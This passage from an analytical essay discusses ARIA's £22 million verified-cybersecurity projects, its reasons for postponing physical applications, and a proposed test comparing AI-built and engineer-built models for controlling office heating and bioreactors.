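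The eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. Their call set a strict routine in which each team spends six weeks building and verifying something, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the team then spends a week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. The call set a start date of 1 September 2026, and as of early December ARIA had not published any of the red team's findings.

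ARIA's explanation for starting with computers is reasonable. Dalrymple said that feedback comes much faster in information technology, and that AI might change society too soon for slower work to matter. The programme also ends in 2027, and few electricity companies would let a new kind of controller run a grid by then. AI has also been finding old flaws in widely used software, which makes the need for verified software urgent.

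But ARIA also moved to the subject where the gap between model and reality is smallest. The call implies this when it defines "pure cyber" as attacks that consist of sending bits through wires, and argues that the possibilities are therefore bounded and can in principle be described in full. That argument would not hold for a pharmaceutical supply chain. The call leaves out deception of staff, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical side channels, and estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

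ARIA treated AI's rapid progress as a reason to postpone the physical applications. If AI had become as good at modelling the physical world as at proving theorems, that progress would have been a reason to expand them. This is only mild evidence for Dickson, because urgency and the deadline could explain the choice even if ARIA had no doubts about modelling. Still, Dickson would agree with Ammann's remark in the thesis that as proof becomes easier, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Dickson would also agree with Ammann (2026), who adds in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

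### A test with fresh measurements

A verified physical system with an AI-built model would be much better evidence than a funding decision. Measurements can show that a model of a physical thing is wrong without anyone having to ask what the user meant, which is one advantage such models have over specifications.

Heating in office buildings would be a good place to start. AI agents would write a cautious model from building drawings and last year's records, and heating engineers would write another without seeing it. The researchers would freeze both models, prove a controller safe under each, and then record what happens in other buildings and in weather missing from those records. If 10,000 independent checks found no temperature that a model rules out, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 checks in 10,000 would fail under similar conditions.

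They would also have to measure how well each controller heats the building, since a model that allows a wide enough range of outcomes is never wrong. Researchers at the University of York make the related point that accurate predictions from a learned world model are not enough for safety assurance.

If the AI's model was wrong no more often than the engineers' and kept the offices as warm, Dickson's prediction would have failed for buildings, which engineers already understand well. A bioreactor, a tank in which living cells make a drug, is also on ARIA's list and would be a harder test. Cells can mutate or become infected, and engineers' list of what can go wrong is probably much less complete than it is for buildings. If an AI-built model held up there for a year, on batches its makers had never seen, that would be good evidence for Ammann's side.
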